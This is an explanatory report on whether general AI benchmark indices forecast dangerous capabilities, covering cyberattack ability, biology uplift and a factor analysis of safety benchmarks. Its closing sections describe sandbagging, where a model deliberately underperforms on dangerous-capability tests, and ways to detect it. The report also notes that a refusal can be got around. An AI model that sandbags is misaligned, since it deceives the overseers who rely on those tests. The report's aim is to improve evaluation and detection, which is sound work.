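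The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and each company has had only one such change. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from the same training method later, without much help from automated research. If AI is speeding up its own development, progress could keep accelerating, whereas a one-time improvement in training would lead to a faster but roughly steady pace.

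Measuring progress by pretraining loss would give yet another answer. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The Capabilities Index did not accelerate nearly as much, so the relation between loss and general ability is too unstable to convert one trend into the other.

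Forecasts that predict benchmark results well may still predict performance on real work poorly. Some forecasters use the Capabilities Index to estimate METR's time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data on how models perform inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks models could complete at OpenAI, a gap of about five doublings, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks.

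The tasks differ in more than length, so the comparison cannot show which of the two better predicts dangerous capabilities. For safety, overestimating is less harmful than underestimating, since it leads to direct tests earlier than necessary. But if a trigger is always far too early, the people who have to act on it may stop trusting it.

### The jump in hacking ability

Cyberattacks are the dangerous capability with the most public test results. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Anthropic said the model was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this claim by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. Most of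 the benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a known weakness.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A forecaster extrapolating that trend would have expected a model as capable as Mythos Preview around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Early comparisons had missed much of this lead. Some used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated, including Cybench, which Apollo Research had used for its forecasts a year earlier. This is the ceiling problem again, and here it hid the more dangerous model's advantage. The gap became clear only with newer, harder tests.

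It is less certain whether general scores would have given warning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, so the model improved at more than hacking. In a later statement, Anthropic put the model about 5.8 points above the trend on its own general index, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, for a lead of about five months. The cyber lead was seven months, with a wide uncertainty interval, so most of the jump in hacking ability seems to have been part of a general improvement.

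However, Anthropic's trend covers only its own models, while Epoch AI's cyber trend covers several companies. *Claude Mythos #3* reports an analysis by Ramez Naam, who put Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's general index. He found that it broke Anthropic's trend but not the trend across all companies, because Claude models had previously been well behind OpenAI's. On that reading, the hacking ability was an outlier, and a general score would have given little warning of it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes whether the analysis is meaningful. Comparing each model's cyber score with its general score, without using dates, would settle the question better.

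Specialised indices can also hide differences within a field, so even a general score that perfectly predicted "cyber ability" would not show whether a model had become better at finding weaknesses in software or at exploiting them. Epoch AI found strong evidence that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting weaknesses, but weaker evidence that it was better at finding them, because no unsaturated benchmark measured the ability to find them. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, so greater spending could explain part of the rise. In curl, which is among the most heavily checked software in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

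### From test scores to real-world help

Public evidence is less clear on how closely general scores track skill in biology and chemistry. Another problem in these fields is that a test score measures what a model can do alone, while the danger often depends on uplift, which is how much better people do with the model's help than without it. A model could answer expert questions correctly and still be little help to someone who lacks practical laboratory skills.

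*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) measured uplift directly, in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is a reason not to treat high scores on biology benchmarks as proof of dangerous uplift, but it is weaker evidence that there was no uplift at all. A trial of that size, divided into two equal groups, would fail to detect a rise in success from 10% to 20% more often than not. Today's models are also much stronger than those used in the trial.

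Each step between a general benchmark and real harm makes the prediction less accurate. Suppose a general score correlates at 0.8 with a biology test, and the biology test correlates at 0.6 with uplift. If the general score is related to uplift only through the biology test, it correlates with uplift at 0.48 and explains 23% of the variance. Even a very strong general factor in benchmark scores would not strengthen the weaker correlation between the biology test and what people can do with the model.

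### Safety benchmarks measure something else

Many tests described as safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves, for instance whether it refuses harmful requests, rather than its dangerous capabilities. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight such benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They estimated each model's level on each benchmark from its answers to individual questions, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results.

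One factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Three factors explained 77%:

- Refusal strictness, the tendency to turn down requests that look harmful. Two tests of refusal correlated at 0.89 with each other, but at −0.67 to −0.77 with a test that rewards answering harmless requests that only look dangerous.
- Truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).
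- Contextual harm, which correlated with refusal strictness at 0.65.

The strong negative correlations mean that these benchmarks do not form a positive manifold. A model that refuses everything would do very well on some and very badly on another, so an average score mainly reflects which kinds of test it includes.

The number of factors is less certain. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot clearly decide between them. The contextual harm factor rests mainly on two benchmarks, the only ones scored by searching the answers for particular wording, so some of the correlation between them may come from the scoring method.

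These results concern a model's willingness to help, which is separate from its ability. A model could refuse to explain how to make a weapon but still know how, and someone who got around the refusal would then have access to that knowledge. Another model might comply with every request but know nothing useful. The lack of a general factor among refusal and truthfulness tests is therefore not evidence that dangerous capabilities have separated from general ability. For the same reason, a high refusal score can't replace a test of what the model can do.

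### Using both kinds of test

General scores are most useful as an early warning because they keep rising while models still score 0% on direct tests of a dangerous capability. CyScenarioBench, one of the tests in Epoch AI's cyber index, asks models to carry out a simulated attack from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0% on it, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, and Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. A score of 0% does not show how close a model is to succeeding, but a general index or a set of easier cyber tests can at least show whether it is getting closer.

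Direct tests are necessary because a single exceptional model can do serious damage, and a prediction that is accurate on average may still miss a model trained heavily on cybersecurity. If specialisation produces more extreme prediction errors than a normal distribution predicts, even a trigger with a large safety margin will miss more models than calculated. Developers should therefore base the margin on the largest errors they have seen, and recalculate it when training methods change.

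Comparing the two kinds of score can also help detect a model that deliberately does badly on a dangerous-capability test, since it would score well below what its general ability predicts. A low score could also reflect a gap in the model's skills, so it would be a reason to investigate further. Patterns within a test offer another clue, because a model that is holding back may fail easy questions and pass hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious on only some questions of a refusal benchmark, and checking for such patterns flagged at least 90% of the altered runs, with a 10% false alarm rate. When the models were equally cautious on every question, it caught only 35%. Comparing the results with each model's earlier scores raised detection to at least 94%. These models were following simple instructions, and one trained to avoid detection could be much harder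 to catch.

Developers can check the trigger by directly testing a random sample of the models that fall below it. If none of 30 such models is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous models below the trigger is probably no higher than about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 models, more than any one company is likely to have, so companies would need to pool their results.
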